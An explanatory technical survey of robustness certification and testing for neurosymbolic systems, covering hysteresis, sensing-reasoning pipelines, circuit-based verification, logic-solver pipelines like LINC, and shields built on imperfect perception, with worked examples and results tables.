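The toy traffic-light classifier could switch from red to green only when green's score leads by 0.2, and back to red only when red's leads by 0.2. If the brightnesses alternate between (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), the ordinary classifier changes its decision on every picture, while this version never does. Switching there and back requires the gap between the scores to move by 0.4, so at least one brightness has to change by 0.057.

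One drawback of hysteresis is delay, since the classifier may report red for a while after the light has turned green. Another is that the decision depends on the past. When green leads by 0.1, the classifier repeats its previous answer. Hysteresis can also prolong the effect of a small change. Suppose green's lead peaks at 0.19 in one run and 0.21 in another, then settles at 0.1 in both. The classifier will keep reporting red in the first run and green in the second for as long as the lead stays at 0.1.

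A system with a rule-based filter can also abstain, returning "uncertain" when the margin is small, but the test should use the margin among permitted classes. If the scores are (0.26, 0.49, 0.25) and the second class is forbidden, the network's own margin of 0.23 seems large, but the permitted margin is only 0.01. Abstaining means fewer definite answers, and someone must decide what the system does when it has none.

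Abstaining on one output in a chain constrains the others. If the colour in the shapes example is uncertain, the remaining outputs must be permitted for both yellow and red, which leaves only "small" and "circle". A narrow lead for yellow or red then no longer affects size or shape. But once red's lead is large enough to count as certain, the layer can output "big" and "square", so a slight change at that point still flips both size and shape.

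## Proving the stability of a whole hybrid system

When rules combine the outputs of several networks, the final output needs its own stability proof, starting from the raw input. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, gave an early definition of what such a proof should show. They studied sensing–reasoning pipelines, in which several networks, called sensors, each estimate the probability of one statement, such as "this is a cat". A reasoning component combines these estimates using weighted rules and outputs a final probability, *R*(*X*), for the input *X*.

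The pipeline is robust at *X* with limits *C*_I and *C*_E if

|*R*(*X*) − *R*(*X* + η)| ≤ *C*_E for every change η of length at most *C*_I

This definition bounds how much a probability can change, which can be enough to guarantee that the decision stays the same. If the system answers "cat" whenever the final probability exceeds 0.5, and that probability is 0.7, any *C*_E below 0.2 means the answer stays "cat".

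The proof has two parts:

1. Show that an input change of length *C*_I moves each sensor's probability by at most some amount, which can differ between sensors.
2. Show that if no sensor moves by more than its own amount, the final probability moves by at most *C*_E.

Interval bounds or randomized smoothing can supply the first part. For a sensor that averages its output over noise of standard deviation σ, an input change of length σ can raise a probability of 0.05 to at most 0.26, and one of 0.02 to at most 0.15. The second part assumes that all the sensors can reach their worst values at the same time. A single change to the picture may not be able to cause this, so *C*_E is safe but can be larger than necessary.

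### One rule, two networks to fool

One of Yang and colleagues' examples has a cat sensor, an animal sensor and the rule "a cat is an animal", with a weight of 5.3. Their reasoning component is a Markov logic network, which considers every combination of true and false statements and gives less weight to those that break a rule. Here it multiplies the weight of "a cat but not an animal" by *e*^(−5.3), or about 0.005. If the sensors output *c* for cat and *a* for animal, the final probability of a cat is

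*c* · *k* / (1 − *c* + *c* · *k*), where *k* = *a* + 0.005 · (1 − *a*)

Suppose the picture shows a teapot and an attacker wants the answer "cat":

| | Cat sensor | Animal sensor | Final probability of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Attack fools the cat sensor | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Attack fools both | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Because of the rule, an attacker can't succeed just by fooling the cat sensor, and must also move the animal sensor's output or push the cat sensor's output above about 0.976.

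The rule also improves the guarantee. The final probability rises with both sensor outputs, so it is highest when both are at their upper limits. For a change of length σ, those limits are 0.26 and 0.15, so the final probability is at most 0.05, compared with 0.26 for the cat sensor alone.

Rules can also support a correct answer. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a stop-sign detector's output is guaranteed only to stay above 0.3, while the outputs of detectors for the word "STOP" and for an octagon stay above 0.9. The rules are that the word implies a stop sign and that a stop sign implies an octagon. Combining the three detectors using these rules raises the guaranteed probability of a stop sign to 0.7, so the system can certify the decision. If the rules had no exceptions, the guaranteed probability would be 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.79.

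### When the protection fails

The same rule gives an attacker a new way to hide a real cat. If both sensors start at 0.95 and the attack lowers only the animal sensor to 0.02, the final probability falls to 0.32. The cat sensor is still right, but the system no longer answers "cat". The table's second row has the same sensor outputs, so the reasoning component cannot distinguish an attacked cat from an attacked teapot. It would need further evidence, such as the output of a fur sensor.

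Reasoning can also amplify a small change. With the cat sensor at 0.95, raising the animal sensor by 0.08, from 0.02 to 0.10, raises the final probability by about 0.34, from 0.32 to 0.67.

Requiring an attacker to fool two networks helps little if the same perturbation fools both. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, found this problem in a traffic-sign system that recognises attributes such as colour and shape. Attacks aimed at any single attribute also substantially lowered accuracy on the others, an effect they call attack propagation. In their data, diamond-shaped signs were always white, so a network could use the shape to judge the colour. Training on altered pictures reduced attack propagation.

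The rules may also be wrong. In Japan, where stop signs are triangular, the octagon rule would count against a real stop sign. A network's outputs can also mean something other than what their labels suggest. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that learns to report pedestrians as red lights, since it must stop for both. Its decisions are correct until someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. A robustness proof would not reveal this error, because a network can confuse the two consistently.

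*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) examined a different threat, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data. Across four reasoning tasks, the benefit of reasoning depended strongly on the task's logic, and the networks still learned the trigger.

### Reasoning that cannot amplify

Chen and Zhao prove that one kind of reasoning never adds to the instability of the networks. Their system first estimates the probability of each combination of attributes, such as "red, circle, slash". A probabilistic circuit, a structure that computes probabilities efficiently, supplies the probability of each class given that combination. The final probability is a weighted average:

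*P*(class | picture) = Σ *P*(combination | picture) · *P*(class | combination)

An attack on the picture can change the first factor but not the second. Total variation distance measures the effect as the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. Averaging with fixed numbers can't increase this distance. If the system treats the attributes as independent given the picture, the total shift is also at most the sum of the shifts in the individual attributes.

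For example, if a perturbation can shift at most 0.04 of the probability for colour, 0.03 for shape, 0.05 for the symbol and 0.02 for the text, each class probability shifts by at most 0.14. The leading class can lose 0.14 while its rival gains 0.14, so the decision cannot change if the original margin exceeds 0.28. Unlike the cat rule, this system does not divide by a total that depends on the sensors, so it cannot amplify a change in that way.

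The bound grows with the number of attributes, so Chen and Zhao also propose a more tolerant version that works like an error-correcting code. If the usual attribute combinations of any two classes differ in at least five places, a combination with two wrong attributes is still closest to the right class. The modified system counts such combinations towards that class. Its final probabilities stay the same if the perturbation doesn't change any class's total, including these combinations.

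Too much tolerance makes the stability guarantee worthless. On a task with five digits, Chen and Zhao widened the tolerance until every class accepted every combination. The output then no longer depended on the image, so no perturbation could change it, but accuracy fell to 29.9%.

### Why checking the rules is hard

A Markov logic network's final probability is the ratio of two sums over possible worlds, which are combinations of true and false statements. Each added statement doubles the number of worlds. Computing such sums is a counting problem. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, and answering them can be much harder than finding out whether any solution exists.

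Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as this counting. Their argument shows how a fast robustness checker would reveal the probability itself:

1. Let *Z*₁ be the total weight of the worlds in which the final statement is true and *Z*₀ the total weight of the others. The unknown probability is *Z*₁/(*Z*₀ + *Z*₁).
2. Multiply the weight of every world in the first group by *e*^β, where β is an adjustable number. The probability becomes *e*^β*Z*₁/(*Z*₀ + *e*^β*Z*₁).
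3. As β increases, this probability follows an S-shaped curve. It is steepest where the probability is one half, at β = ln(*Z*₀/*Z*₁).
4. A robustness checker can tell whether a small change in β moves the probability by more than a given amount. Repeated questions locate the steepest point, which gives *Z*₀/*Z*₁ and hence the original probability.

For instance, if the steepest point is at β = 1.386, then *Z*₀/*Z*₁ is 4 and the original probability is 0.2. A quick robustness check would therefore also provide a fast method of counting.

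Because of this result, Yang and colleagues assume that another program can compute the sums, and they derive upper and lower bounds from them. They tested the method on five image and text datasets and reported significantly higher certified robustness than the best network-only methods of the time.

### CARE

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used approximate reasoning so that it could handle many more rules. Its largest test classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal. One sensor predicted the species, and others predicted 85 attributes, such as "furry", and 28 broader groups, such as "big cat". A set of 1,590 rules linked these 163 statements. Another neural network, trained to approximate the Markov logic network, combined the sensors' predictions in time proportional to the number of rules.

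Zhang and colleagues then applied randomized smoothing to the complete pipeline, running all the sensors and the reasoning on 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph. Smoothing works for any classifier, so errors in the approximate reasoning do not invalidate the certificate, though the certified answer may break a rule because of them.

The table gives certified accuracy on 500 photographs with a noise level of 1.0. The radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

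| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 59.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Best earlier method at radius 2.0 | 54.0% | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| One network trained on the extra labels | 51.6% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| CARE | 87.0% | 78.2% | 61.8% |

Much of CARE's advantage is already present at radius 0, so a large part of the gain comes from recognising noisy photographs more accurately. The third row shows that extra labels alone did not produce this gain, but it does not isolate the effect of the rules, because CARE also used many separate networks while the method in that row used one.

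The gains were uneven across the other datasets. On pictures of five-letter words, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 24.8% to 73.6%. Only 50 words were possible, so the system could infer a lot about the letters it could not read from the ones it could. On traffic signs, accuracy at radius 0.4 rose only from 83.3% to 84.4%. For malicious PDF files with up to seven altered features, it rose from 22.6% to 54.5%.

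*COLEP*, a later system of this type, uses probabilistic circuits to make the reasoning exact. It outputs a set of possible answers and certifies how often that set contains the right one when an attacker can change the input within an ℓ2 limit.

### Turning rules into arithmetic

Smoothing treats the pipeline as a sealed box. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, instead convert the rules into arithmetic, so that a program built to verify networks can analyse the whole system. Their main example has two networks that receive the same dashcam picture. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car ahead, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. There are two rules:

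- If there is a red light or a car ahead, brake.
- Either brake or accelerate, but not both.

The conversion works as follows:

1. A compiler rewrites the rules as a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, arranged so that no possible world is counted twice.
2. Each AND becomes a multiplication, each OR an addition, and each NOT a subtraction from 1.
3. The networks' output probabilities become the circuit's inputs. The networks and the circuit now form one graph, which the designers export in ONNX, the standard file format for network verifiers.
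4. A verifier takes the permitted range of every pixel and computes a range for the final probability.

Let *b*, *r* and *c* be the probabilities of braking, a red light and a car ahead. The rules hold if the car brakes, or if it accelerates with no red light and no car ahead. The probability that they hold is therefore

*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)

With *b* = 0.7, *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Manginas and colleagues count a picture as verified if *p* stays above 0.5 for every permitted change.

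Suppose a small change to the picture can move *b* anywhere in [0.6, 0.8], *r* in [0.5, 0.7] and *c* in [0.7, 0.9]. More braking always raises *p*, while a likelier red light or car lowers it. The extremes are therefore

lowest: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612

highest: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.83

The circuit that Manginas and colleagues print has a separate input for "accelerate". Interval arithmetic gives this input its own range, [0.2, 0.4], and forgets that accelerating and braking must add up to 1. It then combines the lowest value of each:

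lowest: 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606

highest: 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.86

The range [0.606, 0.86] contains the true range, so it is valid but looser. Either range is enough to prove that *p* stays above 0.5, but if *p* had to stay above 0.61, only the exact range would be enough.

### Why exact bounds are so expensive

The worst end of each range is clear in advance for the driving rule, but not in general. For example, if two lamps are lit with probabilities *r* and *g*, a rule that requires exactly one to be lit holds with probability *r*(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *r*). Raising *r* increases this probability when *g* is below 0.5 and decreases it when *g* is above 0.5.

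The formula is a straight line in each variable when the others are fixed, so its largest and smallest values occur at the corners, where every variable is at one end of its range. The program therefore needs to check only the corners. Three variables have 8 corners, and each further variable doubles the number.

Before compilation, evaluating even one corner means summing over all the possible worlds, so the full problem combines a search over corners with a counting problem at each. Manginas and colleagues show that it is NP^#P-hard. NP^#P contains the problems that one could solve by guessing a candidate and checking it quickly, if the checker could instantly get the answer to any counting problem. The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), makes the result more precise by proving that a yes-or-no form of the central calculation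 is complete for NP^PP. This means that the calculation belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PP covers questions about whether a count exceeds half of the total.

Compiling the rules means the counting is done only once, before deployment. The search over corners must still be repeated for every input, and it is NP-hard. Interval arithmetic avoids the search but gives a looser range.

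### Adding digits

To measure how much this looseness costs, Manginas and colleagues used a network that reads single handwritten digits and a circuit that adds them. They compared interval arithmetic throughout the system with a mixed method, which used intervals for the network and an exact optimiser for the circuit. With changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one brightness level, the results were:

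| Digits added | Verified with intervals | Verified with exact circuit bounds | Average range, intervals | Average range, exact circuit bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 |

The ranges are for the probability of the correct sum. The loss from using intervals in the circuit is almost zero for up to four digits and 1.64 percentage points for five.

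Longer sums are harder to verify mainly because they contain more digits that could be fragile. If each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of being verifiable, the expected rates for the four rows would be 90.6%, 86.2%, 82.1% and 78.1%, which are close to the exact method's figures.

The exact optimiser soon became impractical. When pixels could change by 0.01, it verified no sums of five or six digits within 72 hours, even with up to 1,024 processor threads. The interval method finished every test on one thread. Marabou, a complete verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per picture to check the digit network without the circuit.

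### Verifying the driving rules

The driving experiment used 3,143 frames from real dashcam videos, with about a fifth reserved for testing. Manginas and colleagues kept only frames in which the car had obeyed both rules. The two networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame. The last column assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per colour value (ε) | Frames verified | ε in brightness levels |
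|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.003 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 0.013 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 0.026 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.00% | 0.26 |

The figure of 0% means that the method couldn't prove any frame stable at that limit, not that the system is unstable. The computed range for *p* extends below 0.5 for every frame, but the true range may stay well above it. Showing instability would require an altered picture that actually brings *p* below 0.5, which an attack such as PGD might find. The system's true robustness at 0.001 could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 100%.

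The circuit is small, so nearly all of this looseness comes from the networks. Using exact bounds for the circuit gave almost the same results. Manginas and colleagues suggest bounding the networks more tightly and training them to be easier to verify. Practical use would need both, because even the largest limit in the table is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The common test limit of 4/255 is about 16 times the largest limit in the table.

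Verifying a frame proves that the networks' outputs continue to satisfy the rules, but the car's action may still change. With *r* and *c* both at 0.05, *p* is 0.99 when *b* is 0.9 and 0.91 when *b* is 0.1, so the car could switch from braking to accelerating without *p* coming near 0.5. Proving that the action is stable requires a separate bound on *b*.

The proof also takes the detector's reading as given. If the detector misses a red light and reports *r* = 0.05, the proof could certify a car that consistently runs the light.

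### Progress in 2026

Several systems from 2026 reduce the computation needed for the reasoning part or make it more trustworthy. *DPNL* (2026) describes a program that explores possible worlds gradually and can stop at any time with certified bounds on the exact probability. If the worlds explored so far contribute 0.62 to "true" and 0.30 to "false", the remaining 0.08 could belong to either, so the probability of "true" is between 0.62 and 0.70. These bounds apply to one fixed set of network outputs. A stability proof would have to cover every set of outputs that a small input change could produce.

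Another method stops the compiler early. AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) explains how to turn a partly finished compilation into two circuits that give lower and upper bounds on the probability. The paper uses them for training, but the lower-bound circuit could in principle replace the full circuit in a verifier's graph. If its output stayed above 0.5 for every permitted change, the exact probability would too.

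Compilers can also introduce errors, and a proof about a wrongly compiled circuit does not establish anything about the original rules. *XLOG* (2026) presents a reasoning engine that produces and checks a proof that the final circuit is logically equivalent to the formula given to the compiler. People must still judge whether that formula expresses what its designers intended.

In November 2026, Marra and colleagues listed determining when guarantees for individual components extend to a complete system as an open research problem. Where full certification would take too many resources, they suggest bounding the probability of failure, certifying some components separately, or giving guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. For the driving system, one such condition might be that the detector's estimates of red lights and cars are correct to within 0.1. Engineers would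 then have to test this condition on the road.

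## Testing hybrid systems

Existing proofs that a whole system is stable cover only tiny input changes or particular kinds of rules. For anything else, engineers have to run tests, usually to find out whether adding rules has made the system more stable than the network alone.

### A fair comparison

A fair test runs the network alone and the whole system on the same inputs, with the same random or accidental changes. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) makes this comparison for tasks like adding handwritten digits. Both systems read the pictures with the same type of convolutional network. One then passes the result to a small trained network, and the other to a program that does the addition. The paper tests both systems on the same 15 corruptions, such as fog and motion blur, and limits attacks on both to a change of 0.03 per pixel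 and 100 steps.

Attacks on each system should have the same perturbation limit and computing effort, but each system needs its own search. A perturbation found by attacking the network alone may push it towards an answer that the rules forbid, which the system will then correct, while another perturbation of the same size might get past the rules. The search therefore has to target the system's final output. With the rule that a cat is an animal, for instance, an attacker should look for a change that moves both sensors. Hard if-then rules hide the gradient, as rounding does, so testers must approximate them with smooth functions or search without gradients.

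Testers should report accuracy alongside every stability figure. A filter that always answers "brake" never changes its answer, but if 60% of the test lights are red, it is right only 60% of the time. Testers can also report the share of inputs on which the system is right both before and after the perturbation. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) also separates stability from accuracy, for systems that reason over many steps. It defines stability as keeping the mismatch between expected and observed evidence within limits, which does not imply that the answer is correct.

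### Cancelled and created flips

Suppose a tester makes a small change to each of 1,000 inputs and records whether the network's decision and the system's final decision flip:

| | System flips | System does not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network flips** | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| **Network does not flip** | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The rules cancel 70 of the network's 120 flips and create 20 new ones, so the flip rate falls from 12% to 7%. A tester who reran only the 120 inputs that had flipped the network's decision would miss the 20 new flips, count 50, and report 5%.

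A forbidden class can cause both effects. Suppose the rules forbid the second of three classes. If the scores change from (0.48, 0.46, 0.06) to (0.46, 0.48, 0.06), the network's output changes from the first class to the second, but the system still outputs the first. If the scores change from (0.26, 0.49, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.49, 0.26), the network outputs the second class both times, but the system switches from the first class to the third.

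The two systems differ on 90 inputs. If the rules had no overall effect on stability, those inputs would split roughly 45 to 45, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. A split of 70 to 20 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two systems on the same inputs, is based on this reasoning.

A net reduction in flips can still make the system more dangerous, for example if the cancelled flips were between "red" and "amber" and the created ones were between "brake" and "accelerate". A cancelled flip can also leave the system giving the same wrong answer to both the original and the perturbed input.

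### Violations and interventions

A low flip rate is little evidence that the network rarely breaks the rules or that the filter rarely intervenes. Suppose exactly one lamp must be lit. A flip from "red only" to "green only" breaks no rule, so the filter does nothing. If the network outputs "both lit" before and after the input change, and the filter replaces this with "red only" each time, there are two violations in the raw output and two interventions, but no flip.

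*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes attacks that try to make a network break a rule about the evidence for its answer, whether or not the answer changes. Ordinary attacks, which try to change the predicted class, are a special case. The proposed attacks could find violations that would be missed by counting only changed answers.

The intervention rate is the share of inputs on which the filter changes the network's output. Suppose it is 2% in clear weather and 30% in fog. The flip rate might stay low in fog because the filter falls back on the same cautious action, but the higher intervention rate shows that the network has become unreliable. Testers should also count how many interventions correct a wrong answer and how many spoil a right one. If the filter guarantees that its output obeys the rules, the final violation rate is zero by design, so only the violation rate before filtering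 is informative.

### Language models with a logic solver

Some hybrid systems use a language model to translate a problem into logic and a solver to work out the answer. Olausson and colleagues introduced one such system, LINC, in 2023. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested whether LINC is robust to changes in wording that preserve the logic.

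The study used 81 problems, each with premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain given those premises. Each problem also has a second version, termed "counterfactual" in the study, in which implausible nouns replace the main ones. For example, "All cats are mammals, and Tom is a cat" might become "All kettles are mammals, and Tom is a kettle". It still follows that Tom is a mammal.

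LINC's language model translates every sentence into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A solver called Prover9 then determines the answer. The system repeats this ten times and takes a majority vote, leaving out translations that Prover9 cannot read. Bansal and colleagues compared it with the same language models answering directly and with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning first. These methods also got ten attempts and a vote. Each cell gives accuracy on the original problems, then on the reworded ones:

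| Language model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3, 7B | 85.2% → 44.4% | 87.7% → 61.7% | 60.5% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 84.0% → 65.4% | 87.7% → 86.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 92.6% → 81.5% | 88.9% → 90.1% | 70.4% → 74.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 90.1% → 72.8% | 92.6% → 90.1% | 69.1% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 86.4% → 48.1% | 92.6% → 72.8% | 60.5% → 55.6% |

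LINC's accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. The accuracy of direct answers fell by 11 to 41 points. The results differ because the solver treats "cat" and "kettle" as arbitrary labels, and changing labels consistently does not affect a proof.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that LINC is more robust than chain of thought but performs worse overall. When the problems were reworded, chain of thought's accuracy fell sharply with two of the five models and was about as steady as LINC's with the other three. It was still more accurate than LINC on the reworded problems with all five models.

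The small test set of 81 problems also weakens the evidence for robustness. Each problem is worth 1.2 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 5 points. Equal accuracy can also hide flips. With the smaller Qwen model, LINC solved 54 problems in each version, but as many as 27 could have gone from right to wrong and another 27 from wrong to right. The totals for each answer stayed nearly the same, but they don't track individual problems either.

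### The fragile step is translation

Prover9 applies logic exactly, so LINC's errors come mainly from the translation. Suppose one premise says that all dogs bark and another that Rex is a cute dog. If the language model writes "Dog" in the first and "CuteDog" in the second, Prover9 cannot derive that Rex is a dog. It returns "uncertain" when the right answer is that Rex barks.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) points out that a sentence can have more than one translation and that the choice of terms affects what a solver can infer. The language model therefore has to make such choices, but either term would be fine if the model used it consistently.

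Prover9 could not process some other translations at all. This happened with 341 of LINC's 2,040 translations (17%) on a larger set of 204 problems with ten attempts each. Common causes were missing brackets and terms that changed form between premises, such as "Likes(x, y)" becoming "Likes(x)".

Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the translations by having the language model reason about each sentence before translating it. On the larger set, this raised average accuracy over the five models from 59.0% to 64.6%, still below the 70.1% from chain of thought. The share of unusable translations did not fall. In preliminary tests, they also sent Prover9's error messages back to the model so it could retry. More translations then ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) instead trains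 smaller models on extra translation examples and adds a separate checker for terms with the wrong number of arguments.

The changes a tester chooses can affect which method looks robust. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, placed one, two or four irrelevant sentences before a problem. Some were facts, such as the distance between two towns, and others were truisms, such as "True is not false". These additions harmed the performance of systems that translate a problem into logic and then run a solver. A language model reasoning in ordinary prose can ignore a sentence about distances, but these systems have to translate it, and one malformed formula can stop the solver.

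They also negated premises, changing "men are mortal" to "men are immortal", which affected every method. They call these changes counterfactual too, but here the right answer reverses, so a system that kept its answer would be wrong. The two studies' "counterfactual" results are therefore not comparable.

Paraphrasing a mathematical problem can make it easier or harder for a language model to formalize. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) tested two models on translating problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On the first attempt, 37.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's translations of the original wordings compiled, compared with 45.3% and 47.2% for two sets of paraphrases. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 9.7% for the original wordings and 7.3% and 7.0% for the paraphrases. The paraphrases came from language models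 that had been given the formal statements, which may have made them easier to translate. In addition, a translation can compile but have the wrong meaning.

Simple requirements can be more stable. *LTLGuard* (2026) translates sentences such as "Every order is eventually shipped" into temporal logic, which expresses what must happen over time. Even its basic version was largely unaffected by rephrasing. The tests count a group of paraphrases as robust if all of them produce the same formula, and separately mark groups whose shared formula is wrong.

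### A sound shield with unreliable perception

In LINC, an exact solver relies on an unreliable translator. A shield for a moving machine has a similar weakness if it relies on a neural network to locate the machine from camera images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with a shield that would be safe given the true state, then account for the network's errors.

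A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a system whose true state is hidden from the controller, which gets only imperfect readings of it. Scarbro and Mangal assume that they know exactly how actions change the state, but estimate from labelled pictures how often each state produces each reading. If the network outputs "left" for 90 of 100 pictures taken left of the centreline, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.82 and 0.95, so they use that interval instead of the single estimate of 0.90.

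The shield then works as follows:

1. It keeps a range for the probability of each possible state.
2. After every action and reading, it recalculates the ranges, allowing for every error rate within the intervals.
3. It permits an action only if the probability that the action is safe is at least β in the worst case.

Their worked example has two states, which could be "road clear" and "road blocked". The probability that the road is clear starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now reads "clear", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the road is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is blocked. The worst case combines the lowest starting probability with the least informative error rates:

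0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.54

If accelerating is safe only on a clear road, a shield with β = 0.6 forbids it. A shield that used the middle of each range would put the probability at 0.73 and permit it.

The guarantee has two layers. With probability at least λ over the collection of the labelled data, all the intervals contain the true error rates. If they do, the machine stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least

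(β · γ)^*H*

where γ is the lowest probability that a permitted action keeps the machine safe when the shield knows the true state. In all four of their simulated tasks, γ was 1. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 36% for 20 steps but only 0.6% for 100.

The first layer is also demanding, because it needs a confidence interval for each error rate. TaxiNet, a task in which an aircraft follows a runway centreline, has 16 states and 16 readings, with one error rate for each of the 256 pairs. Adding up the intervals' chances of error means that 95% confidence in all of them requires about 99.98% confidence in each, which makes the intervals wider and the shield more conservative.

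The table compares this shield with one that uses single estimates of the error rates. A run is stuck if the shield forbids every action. For each shield, the figures come from whichever of nine β values gave the fewest failures, so they are slightly optimistic.

| Task and shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| TaxiNet, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |
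| Obstacle avoidance, single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle avoidance, intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

On TaxiNet, the extra caution prevented failures without reducing the number of completed runs. In the obstacle task, where 50 states share only three readings, it prevented failures mostly by stopping the machine. Being stuck counts as safe under the guarantee, but an aircraft stuck on a runway may need someone to intervene.

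An older type of shield ignores probabilities and considers only which states are possible. On TaxiNet, it blocked almost every run from the start. When the readings nearly identified the state, as in a pole-balancing task, all the shields finished 97–99% of runs safely, so using intervals did not improve safety. Intervals also take much more computation, and the method was impractical for pole balancing, which has 82 states, and for a task with 344 states.

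The guarantee covers how often the network misreads ordinary pictures, not whether an attacker can make it misread a particular one. The study's "adversarial" tests use the most harmful error rates within the intervals and leave the pictures unchanged. If an attacker made the network misread every picture, the error rates would fall outside the intervals and the guarantee would no longer apply. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) warns that formal guarantees about a system's symbolic beliefs can encourage too much trust in a pipeline that still depends on perception, and advises checking the perception model's probabilities in the setting where the system will run.

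### Does an explicit concept layer protect a system?

Many hybrid systems have a concept layer, in which a network identifies the objects or attributes in an input before rules combine them. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested whether this layer helps when pictures contain more objects than the training pictures did. Adding objects is a larger change than a small perturbation, but the test separates errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

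In one task, the system must say whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A model that processes images and text was trained on three-digit rows to give the answer directly. It got 99.8% of three-digit rows right but only 52.0% of seven-digit rows, close to guessing. In a second system, a model without this training only read the digits, and a logic circuit applied the rule. This system got 97.4% of three-digit rows and 60.3% of seven-digit rows right. The circuit made no mistakes, so the system's errors came from reading the digits.

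The effect of a misreading depends on the rule. One misread digit always changes the odd-or-even answer, but a second one changes it back. With seven digits, the model read 48.8% of pictures correctly, yet the final answer was right for 60.3%. Another task asks whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. With seven objects, the model read 62.4% of pictures correctly and the final answer was right for 92.2%, because many misreadings do not affect whether the rule holds. Addition has no such tolerance, and both figures were 52.1%.

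*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* compares a network with a system that has the same image encoder, training data and training procedure but passes its readings of each image to logical rules. Planting a trigger in the training data is a different threat from making a small change to an input, so the attack's success rates do not apply to small perturbations, but the test shows what a concept layer can block.

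In one task, the system multiplies a handwritten digit by a known digit. With the simplest trigger, an attacker who wanted the answer 13 succeeded 60% of the time against the plain network and never against the hybrid, because no two digits multiply to 13. When the attacker wanted 0, both systems answered 0 99.9% of the time, since reading the picture as 0 always produces that answer. In a driving task, the rules blocked the contradictory command "forward and stop" every time but did little to stop "forward".

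When an attack only had to cause some wrong answer, the rules usually gave little protection, because a sum based on a misread digit still obeys them. An ordinary perturbation that changes a concept can get past the rules in the same way.

### Noise tests from 2026

Noise tests of several hybrid systems from 2026 have given mixed results. In *Bayesian-Symbolic Integration for Uncertainty-Aware Parking Prediction* (2026), noise in the inputs and labels reduced the accuracy of every model. Rules alone were fairly stable but less accurate to begin with, and combinations of a network and rules were the most robust.

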